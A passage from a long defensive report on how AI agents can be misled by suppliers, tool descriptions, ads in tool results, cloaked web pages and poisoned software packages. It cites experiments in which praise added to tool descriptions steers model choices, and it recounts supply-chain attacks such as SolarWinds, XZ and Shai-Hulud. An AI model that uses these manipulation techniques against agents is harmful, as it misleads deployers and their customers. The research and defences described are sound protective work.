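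Independent programs monitor such services for loans that are no longer covered by their collateral, then pay off those loans and keep the collateral. This normally protects the lender, but the programs could now repay about a dollar of debt and receive a token worth $2,200. Moonwell's risk managers quickly cut the limits on new borrowing, but correcting the price required a vote by token holders and a waiting period of several days. The service was left with about $1.78 million in debts it couldn't recover.

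The supplier's number was right, but Moonwell used it incorrectly. Signature checks, publisher checks and tests of the supplier would all have passed. Comparing the new price with the previous one would have caught the error immediately, because the price appeared to have fallen by more than 99.9 percent. Moonwell could also have run the new calculation alongside the old one for an hour before relying on it. An agent's deployer can do the same whenever a feed or the code that reads it changes.

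The programs that acted on these feeds followed fixed rules. A language model might have flagged a price of $1.12 for something that cost $2,200 the day before, but there is little reason to expect this, since agents in the poisoned-dataset experiments flagged a problem in only 6 percent of runs.

### How the incidents came to light

Incident reports prove that a failure is possible, and they often describe how it happened in more detail than an experiment does. They can't show how common such failures are, because the available counts are of downloads, installs and payments, not victims, and nobody has a good figure for how many deployers used similar tools without trouble.

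The reported cases are only those that somebody noticed, sometimes by luck. A bug in the LiteLLM malware froze McMahon's laptop, and if the attackers had tested their code more carefully, the package might have stayed up much longer. Zenity Labs happened to be preparing a talk. The losses at Mango and Moonwell were hard to miss because they happened on public blockchains. A price feed that made a haulage company overpay by half a cent a litre would leave no such trace and might never be reported.

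The attackers behind the false Postmark server, the fake exchange servers and the LiteLLM package put ordinary malicious code where an agent would run it, and didn't try to deceive the model. Only the Paperclip skills relied on written instructions. This fits the result of Kraishan's search of registry servers, which found no hidden instructions. It suggests that a deployer should check publishers, pin versions and restrict what tools can reach before spending much on scanners that read tool descriptions. But the companies that reported these cases are experienced at finding malicious code, and they may be missing attacks that use only written instructions.

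## Suppliers whose interests differ from the deployer's

A supplier can mislead an agent without the break-ins, impersonation or mistakes behind most of those incidents. Suppose one fuel dealer pays the ordering service a 2 percent commission and another pays 0.5 percent. On a €24,000 order, the service earns €480 from the first dealer or €120 from the second, so it earns €360 more if the agent picks the first.

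The supplier can favor the first dealer by listing it at the top, leaving the second dealer out, showing the second dealer's price from before this morning's cut, or writing "recommended" beside the first name and "subject to availability" beside the second. Its answers would still pass checks of origin and integrity.

### When skewing pays

Let g be what the supplier gains each month by skewing its answers, p the chance that the deployer catches it in a given month, and L what the supplier loses if caught. Skewing pays when

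g > p × L

A supplier that gains $10,000 a month by skewing its output, and would lose a $400,000 contract if caught, is deterred only if the monthly chance of detection, p, is above 10,000/400,000, or 2.5 percent. The threshold is the same for a supplier that keeps skewing until someone notices. Detection takes 1/p months on average, so the expected gain is $10,000/p, which is more than $400,000 if p is below 2.5 percent. The reasoning follows Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime.

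L is easy to overestimate. A $400,000 contract with a 20 percent profit margin is worth only $80,000 to the supplier, which raises the threshold to 12.5 percent a month. If only $20,000 of that profit remains and the supplier doesn't expect a renewal, the threshold is 50 percent. The customer must also be sure enough of its findings to leave.

The supplier also chooses the size of the bias, and a small one can earn it more. With weekly readings, the cumulative-sum test described earlier detects a bias of €0.006 a litre after it has cost the haulage company €1,260. A bias of €0.002 goes undetected for so much longer that it costs €8,400, unless the company retunes the test.

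### How much an interested adviser can convey

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission* explains why a biased adviser's report carries less information even when the listener knows about the bias. Suppose a tank-monitoring service tells the haulage company how much diesel to order for a depot. The depot needs between 0 and 10,000 litres, with every amount equally likely, and only the service knows the true need. The service earns a commission on volume, so it wants the company to order 1,000 litres more than the depot needs.

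If the company took each figure literally, the service would add 1,000 litres to it. The company would learn to subtract 1,000, the service would then add 2,000, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. A vaguer report can remain credible, though. The service could report only whether the need is below or above 3,000 litres, and the company could order the middle of the reported range, 1,500 or 6,500 litres. When the need is exactly 3,000, the service wants an order of 4,000, which is 2,500 litres from either option. It prefers the smaller order when the need is lower and the larger one when the need is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

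The standard version of the model assumes that each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual order and the order it wants. The size of the conflict then determines the cut-off points.

| Extra litres the service wants | Most reports it can credibly distinguish | Typical error in the order (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 575 litres |
| 500 | 3 | 1,260 litres |
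| 1,000 | 2 | 1,760 litres |
| 2,500 or more | 1 | 2,890 litres |

With only one possible report, the company learns nothing and may as well always order 5,000 litres.

The model covers claims that are free to make and impossible to check. Claims that can be checked are more informative. Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if a seller can prove its quality, a sceptical buyer will treat silence as bad news, which gives the seller a reason to disclose. Both results assume a listener that knows about the conflict of interest and allows for it. An AI agent may not do this, and several groups have tested whether it does.

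### Praise in a tool's description

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. They ran each case in both orders, 516 cases in all, and counted how often the model called each copy correctly. One edit added a sentence saying that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and should be used whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then correctly called the edited copy in 78.3 percent of cases and the original in 10.5 percent.

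That sentence is partly an instruction, which makes it similar to the hostile definitions discussed earlier. But simple boasts also increased usage. With GPT-4.1, calling the tool the most effective and widely recommended gave it 4.5 times the original's usage, and claiming it was "actively maintained" gave it 4.3 times. Combining several edits raised the ratio to about 12. The boasts also worked on the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B, but famous names and user counts had almost no effect, so a description that increases a tool's usage with one model may not do so with another.

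Advertising is a bigger problem if it makes agents choose worse tools. Wang (2026) tested this in *Advertising to Agents*, a preregistered study of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Four kinds of uncheckable praise together raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. Adding one checkable specification raised that share no more than adding one superlative did.

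Praise led both models to choose tools whose numeric limit was too small for the job, but never tools that covered the wrong region or language. Nano picked a tool with too small a limit in 16 percent of trials without praise and 51 percent with it, while mini went from 0 to 21 percent. The worst case was a request involving a 300-megabyte file, where nano, with praise, chose a tool limited to 5 megabytes 80 percent of the time. It did so half the time even without praise, so it was already poor at this comparison.

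Listing each tool's limits in separate fields, without the sales text, raised nano's correct choices from 49 to 88 percent. Most of the gain came from removing the praise, since nano chose correctly 84 percent of the time when the descriptions were ordinary prose without it. A deployer with a handful of approved tools can get the same effect by writing the descriptions itself. A warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners had much less effect, changing the choices of one model out of five in an earlier, exploratory part of the work.

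Models also choose some tools more often than equivalent ones without any supplier paying for it. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models ten groups of five interchangeable tools. Depending on the model, 25 to 38 percent of the choices would have had to change for every tool and list position to get an equal share. Their remedy is to keep only the tools that can do the task and choose among them at random. Suppliers then gain nothing from sales language, but it also means not looking for the best supplier, so the method suits tools that are equivalent.

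### Position and sponsorship labels

Purchasing agents choose products as well as tools. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly shuffled positions, prices, ratings and badges in 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories, so that they could trace differences in choices to the feature that varied. The table gives the estimated effect of two badges on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time.

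| Model | With a "Sponsored" tag | With an "Overall Pick" tag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

The agents slightly discounted advertising but strongly trusted the shop's endorsement, so a platform that sells its endorsements, or gives them to its own products, would gain far more than one that sells labelled ads.

Paid placement can still be worth buying despite the small penalty for the sponsored label, because the label usually comes with a better position. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. By the paper's estimates, a sponsored label would lower the share in the better position from about 22 percent to about 20. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and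 the bias persisted when they received a plain ranked list of data instead of a web page.

Sellers can adapt to the buying habits of AI agents. When another AI model rewrote one product's description without inventing features, the product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. These numbers come from 2025 models and will date quickly, since even a minor update to Gemini moved its preferred row from the bottom to the top.

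Some suppliers will be AI assistants following instructions from whoever runs them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently encouraged it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 people chose e-books that had been randomly picked as sponsored much more often when a chatbot promoted them than when search results did. The chatbot didn't make them significantly more willing to swap the book for a dollar, so by that measure the persuasion did them no clear harm.

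### Paid items in tool results

OpenAI has been testing ads in ChatGPT since January 2026. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), they may appear below the response, where a person can recognise them as ads. An ad in a tool's reply, by contrast, enters the model's context with the rest of the reply, and the user learns that it is an ad only if the model includes the label in its response.

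In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) counted such ads in November 2026. They connected to 101,363 open MCP endpoints, called tools that only read data, and looked for sponsored items and affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission on sales. They found evidence of advertising on 579 endpoints, or 0.57 percent, and 226 of these returned ads during the tests.

Paid content is rare, but the operators who use it usually don't disclose it. Only 9.3 percent of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9 percent of the links hid their destination. The ads varied with the query's topic and with whether the user seemed ready to buy, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same.

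Most of the ads whose type the researchers could identify were affiliate links. An affiliate link doesn't prove that the operator changed the ranking, because the operator may earn a commission on a result that would have come first anyway. The count also leaves out servers that require a login, which a company would normally use to connect to a commercial ordering service.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results include a separate marker for each paid item, naming the advertiser, the reason for showing it and the destination of the link. The client could display the marker regardless of what the model wrote. The server's operator would fill in the marker, so a dishonest operator could leave it blank. But an affiliate code in the link would sometimes show that a blank marker was false, and a false declaration is easier to act on than no declaration.

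### Different pages for agents and people

A website can also show an agent content that its user would not see. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured this in October 2026 on 4,705 of the most popular sites. They requested each page as an ordinary browser and as a declared AI agent, changing only the software name sent with the request. They also repeated the browser requests to measure how much each page varies when the name stays the same.

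Sites refused a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User 21.2 percent of the time and gave it altered content 4.6 percent of the time. The alterations were mostly not aimed at AI, since an unknown research bot received altered pages on 2.9 percent of sites. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive. One of them, a major news publisher, sent AI agents a bank's sponsored copy that it didn't send to human readers or Google's search crawler.

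For a purchasing agent, the refusals may matter more than the cloaking. If some dealers' sites refuse the agent, its comparison omits those dealers, even though none of them has misled anyone. The 21 percent figure is probably too high for a well-known product, because Anthropic's own fetcher, using the company's published addresses, retrieved 77 percent of the pages that had refused the researchers' imitation of it.

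Because the method compares text, it can miss a page where only the price differs, which is the trick a dealer would be most likely to try. A deployer can check for this by having someone open a sample of the same pages in an ordinary browser and compare the prices.

### Pages written to be cited

Generative engine optimisation means writing web pages so that AI search systems cite them. The industry often quotes a visibility gain of "up to 40 percent", which *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) traces to an experiment in which a model received five pages and wrote an answer from them. Adding quotations to one page raised its share of the answer from 19.3 to 27.2 percent, with text near the beginning counting for more. The model was given the page, so the experiment didn't test whether a search would find it.

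Martinez also reviews later results that are less encouraging for the industry. In one benchmark, only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject area had a significant positive effect, and the gains shrank as competitors adopted the same techniques. In another benchmark, which included the search step, rewriting the body of a page made it less likely to be found and cited.

Chen and Koudas (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What Drives AI Citations?*, which analyzed 158,099 answers to commercial questions. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18.1 percent more citations. Within the same website, such pages received 3.4 percent fewer citations than other pages, a difference that was not significant. This suggests that the popular sites were cited for other reasons. Pages whose text closely matched the questions did receive more citations.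 In a market of US internet providers, 64 percent of the citations in ChatGPT's answers went to the providers' own websites.

A page that answers the agent's question directly has a good chance of being cited, and the company with the most reason to write such a page is often the one selling the product. This is a greater risk to the deployer than secret formatting tricks.

### Airline reservation screens

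Suppliers have long ranked options in which they have a stake. Starting in 1976, US airlines put terminals in travel agencies so that agents could search and book flights. By the mid-1980s, airlines owned five of the six reservation systems, and a screen showed only about seven flights. According to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, the airlines' systems listed their owners' flights first. A 1983 analysis for United Airlines estimated that United earned 13 percent more revenue from an agency that used its Apollo system instead of a rival's. United later argued that only about half of that increase came from new sales, and the auditors found too little evidence to settle the figure.

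In November 1984, the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, began to prohibit systems from ranking flights by airline. It also required them to charge all airlines the same booking fees. Open favouritism on the main screen ended, and the systems' owners turned to booking fees to replace the lost revenue. Fees rose by as much as 264 percent on Apollo and 600 percent on American Airlines' Sabre, although some airlines paid less than before.

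The ranking rules also had gaps. They covered only the main screen, so some owners added biased secondary screens, which regulators banned in 1992. Others used criteria that looked neutral but favored their own interests. The US Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) describes complaints that Apollo ranked flights mainly by how close their departure was to the requested time. This pushed convenient one-stop flights below slower connections through the hubs of Apollo's owners. Thirteen years after the first ban, the department responded with a rule about journey time.

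The US Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) abolished most of the rules and kept the ban on biased displays only for a short transition. By then, US airlines had given up most of their stakes in the systems and travellers could compare flights online. The rules had restrained the airlines but left them a reason to cheat, much of which disappeared when they sold the systems.

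### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a live data feed that hundreds of trillions of dollars of loans and derivatives depended on. Every working day, a panel of large banks estimated what they would pay to borrow from one another. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest, which limited how far one bank could move the result. But the banks also held contracts whose value depended on the rate.

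When 16 banks submit estimates, Libor is the average of eight of them, so a bank that shifts an included estimate by a hundredth of a percentage point moves the rate by an eighth of that. On a $100 billion three-month position, this is worth about $310,000. Traders asked colleagues to adjust estimates in their favour and sometimes arranged this with other banks. During the financial crisis, some banks also reported low rates to look healthier than they were. Barclays was the first to settle, in June 2012, and regulators eventually fined the banks billions of dollars.

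IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks in July 2013. They call for controls on conflicts of interest, a code of conduct for those who submit data, records that auditors can check, and rates anchored in real transactions. The last requirement was the hardest to meet because banks had largely stopped making the loans to one another that LIBOR was meant to measure. The head of Britain's financial regulator said in 2017 that one version of LIBOR had rested on 15 transactions in a year. Regulators chose to replace the rate, and the last panel of banks submitting dollar rates closed in June 2023. LIBOR's main successor in the United States uses actual overnight loans, typically worth more than a trillion dollars a day.

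In 2022, a US appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors hadn't proved that the bank's Libor submissions were false, since the bank might have been able to borrow at those rates. A deployer would have the same trouble proving that a vendor's data was false if the vendor always picked the most profitable number from a range of defensible ones.

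### Ratings that the issuer pays for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to charge investors, but since the 1970s the large agencies have mostly charged the companies whose bonds they rate. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, and in 2012 John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used that gap as a natural experiment. They found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did between those dates, and that the difference disappeared once both agencies charged issuers.

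The incentive did the most damage with mortgage securities, where a few banks brought the rating agencies a lot of business. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried exposing credit rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings that issuers quoted in their sales documents. The agencies refused to let issuers quote them, sales of asset-backed bonds stalled because the rules required a quoted rating, and the securities regulator waived that requirement within days. The Act also made it easier to sue and penalize the agencies in other ways. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found in 2015 that after the Act passed, corporate bond ratings became lower, false warnings increased, and downgrades became less informative.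 The agencies had apparently protected themselves from blame without becoming more accurate, and issuers still pay for most ratings.

### What contracts can add

A contract can lower the supplier's gain, raise the chance of catching it or raise its loss. The usual terms do these things unequally.

| Term | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Separates announced changes from suspicious ones | A supplier won't announce a skew |
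| Audit rights | Raise the chance of detection | Small customers can seldom afford an audit |
| Disclosure of paid ranking | Lets the agent discount paid results | Agents discount them only slightly |
| Liability | Raises the loss | The customer has to prove the skew, and contracts often cap damages |
| A flat fee and a ban on commissions | Lowers the gain | Dealers may pay in ways the customer can't see |

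In the earlier example, the supplier gains $120,000 a year from the skew and loses $400,000 if caught, so an audit at the end of each year would deter it if the audit had a better than 30 percent chance of finding the skew. Software contracts often cap damages at a year's fees. If a year's fees were also $400,000, damages at that cap would double the loss and halve the monthly chance of detection needed to deter the supplier, to 1.25 percent. The flat fee is the cheapest term to try. The airline and ratings cases suggest that the most important factor is who pays the supplier and for what.

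The law already requires some disclosure. Pouryousef and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label ads and to show who is behind each one and why the user sees it. They also note that US rules require clear disclosure. These rules were written for people looking at a screen, so a label that reaches only the model may not serve the rules' purpose.

The most demanding contract rules for technology suppliers are in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Its definition of technology services includes data services, so it can cover a live price feed. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must set measurable performance targets and give the customer rights of access, inspection and audit. It must also require the supplier to report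 developments that could affect its ability to deliver the service, and provide for an orderly exit. EU authorities also supervise the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including Bloomberg and the data business of the London Stock Exchange Group.

DORA is mainly about keeping services running. A supplier could list its best-paying partner first and still meet its targets for speed and availability, without breaching the standard terms. A financial firm would have to add performance targets for ranking and completeness to the contract. A haulage company is outside the regulation but can copy its terms if the supplier will negotiate. A deployer whose agent connects to a free public tool server usually has no negotiated contract to enforce.

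### When reputation and competition are enough

Suppliers want to keep their customers, and many economists would expect that to discipline them without audits or regulators. In the model, this effect can be strong when customers warn each other. Suppose a supplier gains $10,000 a month from each of 100 customers by skewing its answers, and losing a customer costs it $400,000. Each customer has a 0.5 percent chance of noticing in a given month. If customers who notice leave quietly, the expected loss is $2,000 per customer per month, so skewing is profitable. But there is a 39 percent chance each month that at least one customer notices. If that customer warns the others and they all leave, the supplier loses $40 million, compared with the $1 million a month it gains from skewing.

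Competition restrains a biased supplier only when customers can recognise a bad answer, tell one another and leave cheaply. Customers of the airline-owned reservation systems Apollo and Sabre couldn't leave cheaply. A travel agency that left early owed 80 percent of the fees for the rest of its contract, and most airlines had to appear in every system because each agency relied mainly on one. The Department of Transportation believed in 1992 that competition for travel agencies made stricter ranking rules unnecessary, but it had changed its mind by 1997. In credit ratings, competition increased the bias because the issuer chose the rating agency and could switch to a more generous one.

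The haulage company is better placed, since it can change ordering services in a week. But it has difficulty recognising a bad answer, because the invoice shows only what it paid, not what a missing dealer would have charged. Two easy checks would help. The company can keep its own list of local dealers and ask any that the service leaves out for a price. It can also phone one listed dealer at random each week and compare the dealer's actual price with the one the service shows. If one price in twelve is out of date, four weekly calls have about a 29 percent chance of finding at least one outdated price.

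That may be just enough to deter the service. Cheating earns it €360 on each weekly order, or €1,560 a month. If being caught costs it a year of honest commissions at 0.5 percent, or €6,240, cheating is unprofitable on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 25 percent a month. But a single wrong price could come from an honest delay, so the company would want to see whether the errors keep favouring the same dealer before it leaves.

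## What software supply-chain security has shown

Most programs contain free code written by strangers, and the user has no contract to enforce against them. Programmers have therefore built technical defences against bad suppliers, and attackers have been testing those defences for years. Many of these defences rely on a copy of a program staying the same until someone replaces it, whereas a live price can change at any time.

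### A signed update, a trusted maintainer and stolen credentials

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020, attackers who had got into the company's build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished program, swapped in a source file containing a backdoor while Orion was being built. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as a normal update, so customers who checked the signature found it valid. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) recounts how this trusted channel took the backdoor to thousands of organisations. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the attackers then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine US government agencies. The first malicious update went out in March, and the public learned of it in December.

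XZ Utils is a compression tool that most Linux systems include. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent its maintainer helpful fixes, while other accounts, probably run by the same attackers, pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor into SSH, the usual way to log in to a server remotely. A small change to the build script assembled the backdoor from files disguised as test data. That change was in the release archive but not in the public source repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor five weeks later because his logins took half a second too long. By then it had reached only development versions of the main Linux systems. Checking who published the release would not have exposed the backdoor, since the attacker was a legitimate maintainer with more than two years of good work.

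Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), was disclosed on 15 September 2025 (CERT/CC, *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem*, 2025). When a developer installed an infected npm package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and keys. It then logged in to npm as that developer and published new versions of the developer's other packages with its own code added. The npm service accepted these versions because the worm had valid credentials. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 infected packages that month (*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, 2025).

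New versions of the worm kept appearing. The November 2025 version infected 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads, and could destroy a user's files if it failed to spread or steal anything, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). For the August 2026 version, ChainDrop, Muncaster (2026) reported more than 400 packages in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than 1,300 on the same day. A month later, a version that researchers had already documented got past npm's malware scanning in four new releases, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*.

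### Thompson's compiler

Reading the source code would not have revealed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the attackers added it during the build. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a more thorough version of this attack that uses a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

Thompson first altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have spotted this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then delete both from the source code. When the altered compiler compiled this clean source, it still produced an altered compiler, which still added the password when it compiled a clean login program.

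David A. Wheeler later developed a test for this. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final program matches the suspect compiler byte for byte, the suspect compiler contains nothing that its source doesn't, unless the second compiler has the same backdoor. SolarWinds now applies a similar idea by building its software in separate environments and comparing the results.

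Both checks need a copy of the finished program, which the deployer doesn't have when a tool server runs on the supplier's machines.

### Lock files

A lock file lists every package a program needs, including the packages those packages need, with an exact version and a hash for each. The installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match, and it won't install a new malicious version until someone updates the lock file. This is how one project on Callum McMahon's laptop avoided the malicious LiteLLM release. As with a tool definition, the hash doesn't help if the file was already malicious when the developer recorded the hash. The lock file also has no effect unless the installer reads it.

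Corelight, a network security company, found in its own lab that pinning a tool server to one version may not fully control what an installer installs. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports the tests, which James Lagermann ran on tool servers that AI coding assistants used on an administrator's workstation. These servers made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so any malicious code in them would have had powerful access.

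One server's configuration named a fixed release and never changed, but the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software development kit. The assistants started servers with uvx, a tool that fetches and launches Python packages. For one community server, uvx ignored the project's lock file and used a looser list of requirements, so it looked up the roughly 60 underlying packages again each time it rebuilt the server's environment.

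An assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and the launcher mostly used a cached copy instead of rebuilding it. The cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. This caching offers some accidental protection. If a malicious package is available for two hours, a server that rebuilds once every 48 hours has about a 4 percent chance of downloading it. At 162 starts a week, a server that fetched packages at every start would fetch them about twice in those two hours.

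Lagermann also reviewed 35 tool servers from two vendors' catalogues and the company's lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public package collection, either at every launch or only at each installation or image build. The risks are quite different, because a server that fetches packages only at installation keeps the same ones afterwards. The 35 weren't a random sample, so the two-thirds share may not hold for other tool servers.

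In the same lab, Corelight froze five servers. It fixed each one to an exact commit (a recorded state of the source code), installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched it directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks the five servers started 457 times, and each one's list of installed packages always matched the list from installation day.

### Missed security fixes

Frozen code doesn't receive security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them security-sensitive, were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which examines Java packages, notes that a patched release protects only the projects that adopt it.

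Lagermann runs a nightly check for known vulnerabilities on the servers he maintains and updates any affected server the next morning. This keeps most of the benefit of freezing, because nothing changes unless someone decides to change it. A haulage company with four tool servers could set up the same check, but someone would have to act on the results.

Frozen copies can also preserve malware. After hosting companies removed the hostile Paperclip skills, copies remained in other repositories and on users' machines. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill is just a folder that the user copies, so nothing alerts people who have copies when the original is withdrawn. A deployer that keeps such folders must itself check them against new warnings.

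### Waiting before installing

A deployer who doesn't freeze everything can still refuse any release less than a few days old, which gives others time to discover a malicious one. William Woodruff, a security engineer, examined ten supply-chain attacks in November 2025 and found that eight had lasted less than a week (Nesbitt (2026)). By his count, a 14-day delay would have avoided all but one.

| Malicious release | Time from release to discovery |
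|---|---|
| TanStack packages, May 2026 | About 20 minutes |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 hours |
| The false Postmark server | 8 days |
| The hostile Paperclip skills | 22 days |
| XZ Utils | About 5 weeks |
| SolarWinds Orion | About 9 months |

The figure for chalk and debug, two JavaScript packages, is from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. A one-week delay would have protected users from only the first two of these attacks. A delay works best against attackers who infect as many packages as possible and are soon noticed. An attacker who expects targets to wait can make the malware harder to notice or have it start later. The malicious Orion updates stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation.

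The blogger insanitybit (2025) objects that Woodruff's figures may not hold once waiting becomes normal, because fewer people would install new releases early and notice problems. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, adds that those who wait benefit from the risks other users take, and proposes that package collections hold back each release for everyone. These objections matter less where automated scanners find the malware, because scanners check new releases without a waiting period. GitHub, which owns npm, scans every new npm version. But people have to confirm what the scanner finds, because npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, and GitHub notes that even a 1 percent false alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily.

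Few projects delayed updates when they had to turn the delay on themselves. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135, or 9 percent, adopted a delay in the ten months after GitHub introduced the option in July 2025. Nearly two thirds of the general delays were seven days long. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day delay the default, except for security fixes (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The default will affect far more projects than the option did, though three days is shorter than the delay most early adopters chose.

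Nobody has yet measured how many infections these delays prevent. The disruption they cause seems modest. One company that required new releases to be seven days old blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones its engineer looked at were ordinary new releases (Jurković, 2026, *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*).

A delay can also fail without anyone noticing. In May 2026, a contributor to Nx, a widely used development tool, installed a malicious package 77 minutes after its release, although the project had set a seven-day delay. The project had pinned its installer to a version too old to recognise the setting, so the installer ignored it (Nesbitt, 2026, *Unfinished Work in Package Security*). Current versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error if a setting is unknown (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Trends*). A deployer can test its own set-up by trying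 to install a package released that morning.

### The Update Framework

A signature doesn't stop an attacker from sending old software. Someone who controls a download server can keep offering last month's version, with a known flaw and a valid signature, so the user never learns that a fix exists. The Update Framework, which Justin Cappos and other researchers designed to survive the theft of some keys, divides signing among four roles.

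| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | A stolen key staying valid for ever |
| Targets | The hash of each package | Swapped or altered packages |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | Mixing old lists with new ones |
| Timestamp | The latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | Passing off an old state as current |

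The user's software remembers the highest version number it has seen and refuses anything lower. It also refuses expired timestamps, so if each timestamp lasts one day, an attacker can replay old files for at most a day before the software detects it. The timestamp key has to be online because the project signs with it so often, but a thief who steals it still can't approve a new package. The project keeps the root key offline, usually split among several people, and uses it to replace the other keys after a theft.

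SolarWinds' update and the malicious XZ release would both have passed the framework's checks, because the attackers used people and systems that were authorized to approve releases. The framework could have stopped Shai-Hulud where developers kept the targets key off their everyday machines. Similarly, since May 2026, npm has let maintainers require a separate approval, with a second login factor, before a release becomes public, so that credentials stolen from an automated system are not enough to publish it (GitHub).

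Expiry dates and version numbers suit a live feed, whereas a lock file does not. If a data vendor signs each diesel price with a sequence number and an expiry time, the agent can reject an old price even though its signature is still valid.

### Lists of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program and their versions. It is mainly used after someone discovers a flaw. When the Log4Shell flaw became public in December 2021, many organisations didn't know which of their programs contained the faulty library and had to search for it. After the SolarWinds attack, a US executive order of May 2021 made SBOMs part of the government's plans for buying software.

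An SBOM wouldn't have stopped any of the three attacks. Orion's SBOM would have listed its usual components and left out the attackers' code. An SBOM that showed the malicious XZ version would have been useful only after Freund reported the problem. An SBOM also has to match what is installed. On Corelight's workstation, an SBOM made at the start of the five weeks would eventually have been wrong about 23 packages. With a remote tool server, the customer has to trust the supplier's SBOM.

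### Build provenance and the TanStack attack

Build provenance is a record of how a package was made, including the source repository and build platform used. SLSA, an open standard, grades this evidence by level. The first level requires the record to exist. The second requires a hosted build platform to sign it. The third also requires the platform to prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing key.

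Sigstore is a free service for signing software without keeping a long-lived key. The build platform proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, for a new key. The platform signs the package, discards the key and records the signature in a public log. A user can then check that a package came from, for example, the official repository of the ordering service's client software.

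This can catch a thief who publishes a package from their own machine, provided that the user requires provenance from the expected repository. It didn't catch the attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, on 11 May 2026. SLSA (2026) describes three steps:

1. The attackers proposed a change to the project, and a badly configured workflow ran their code with the project's own permissions.
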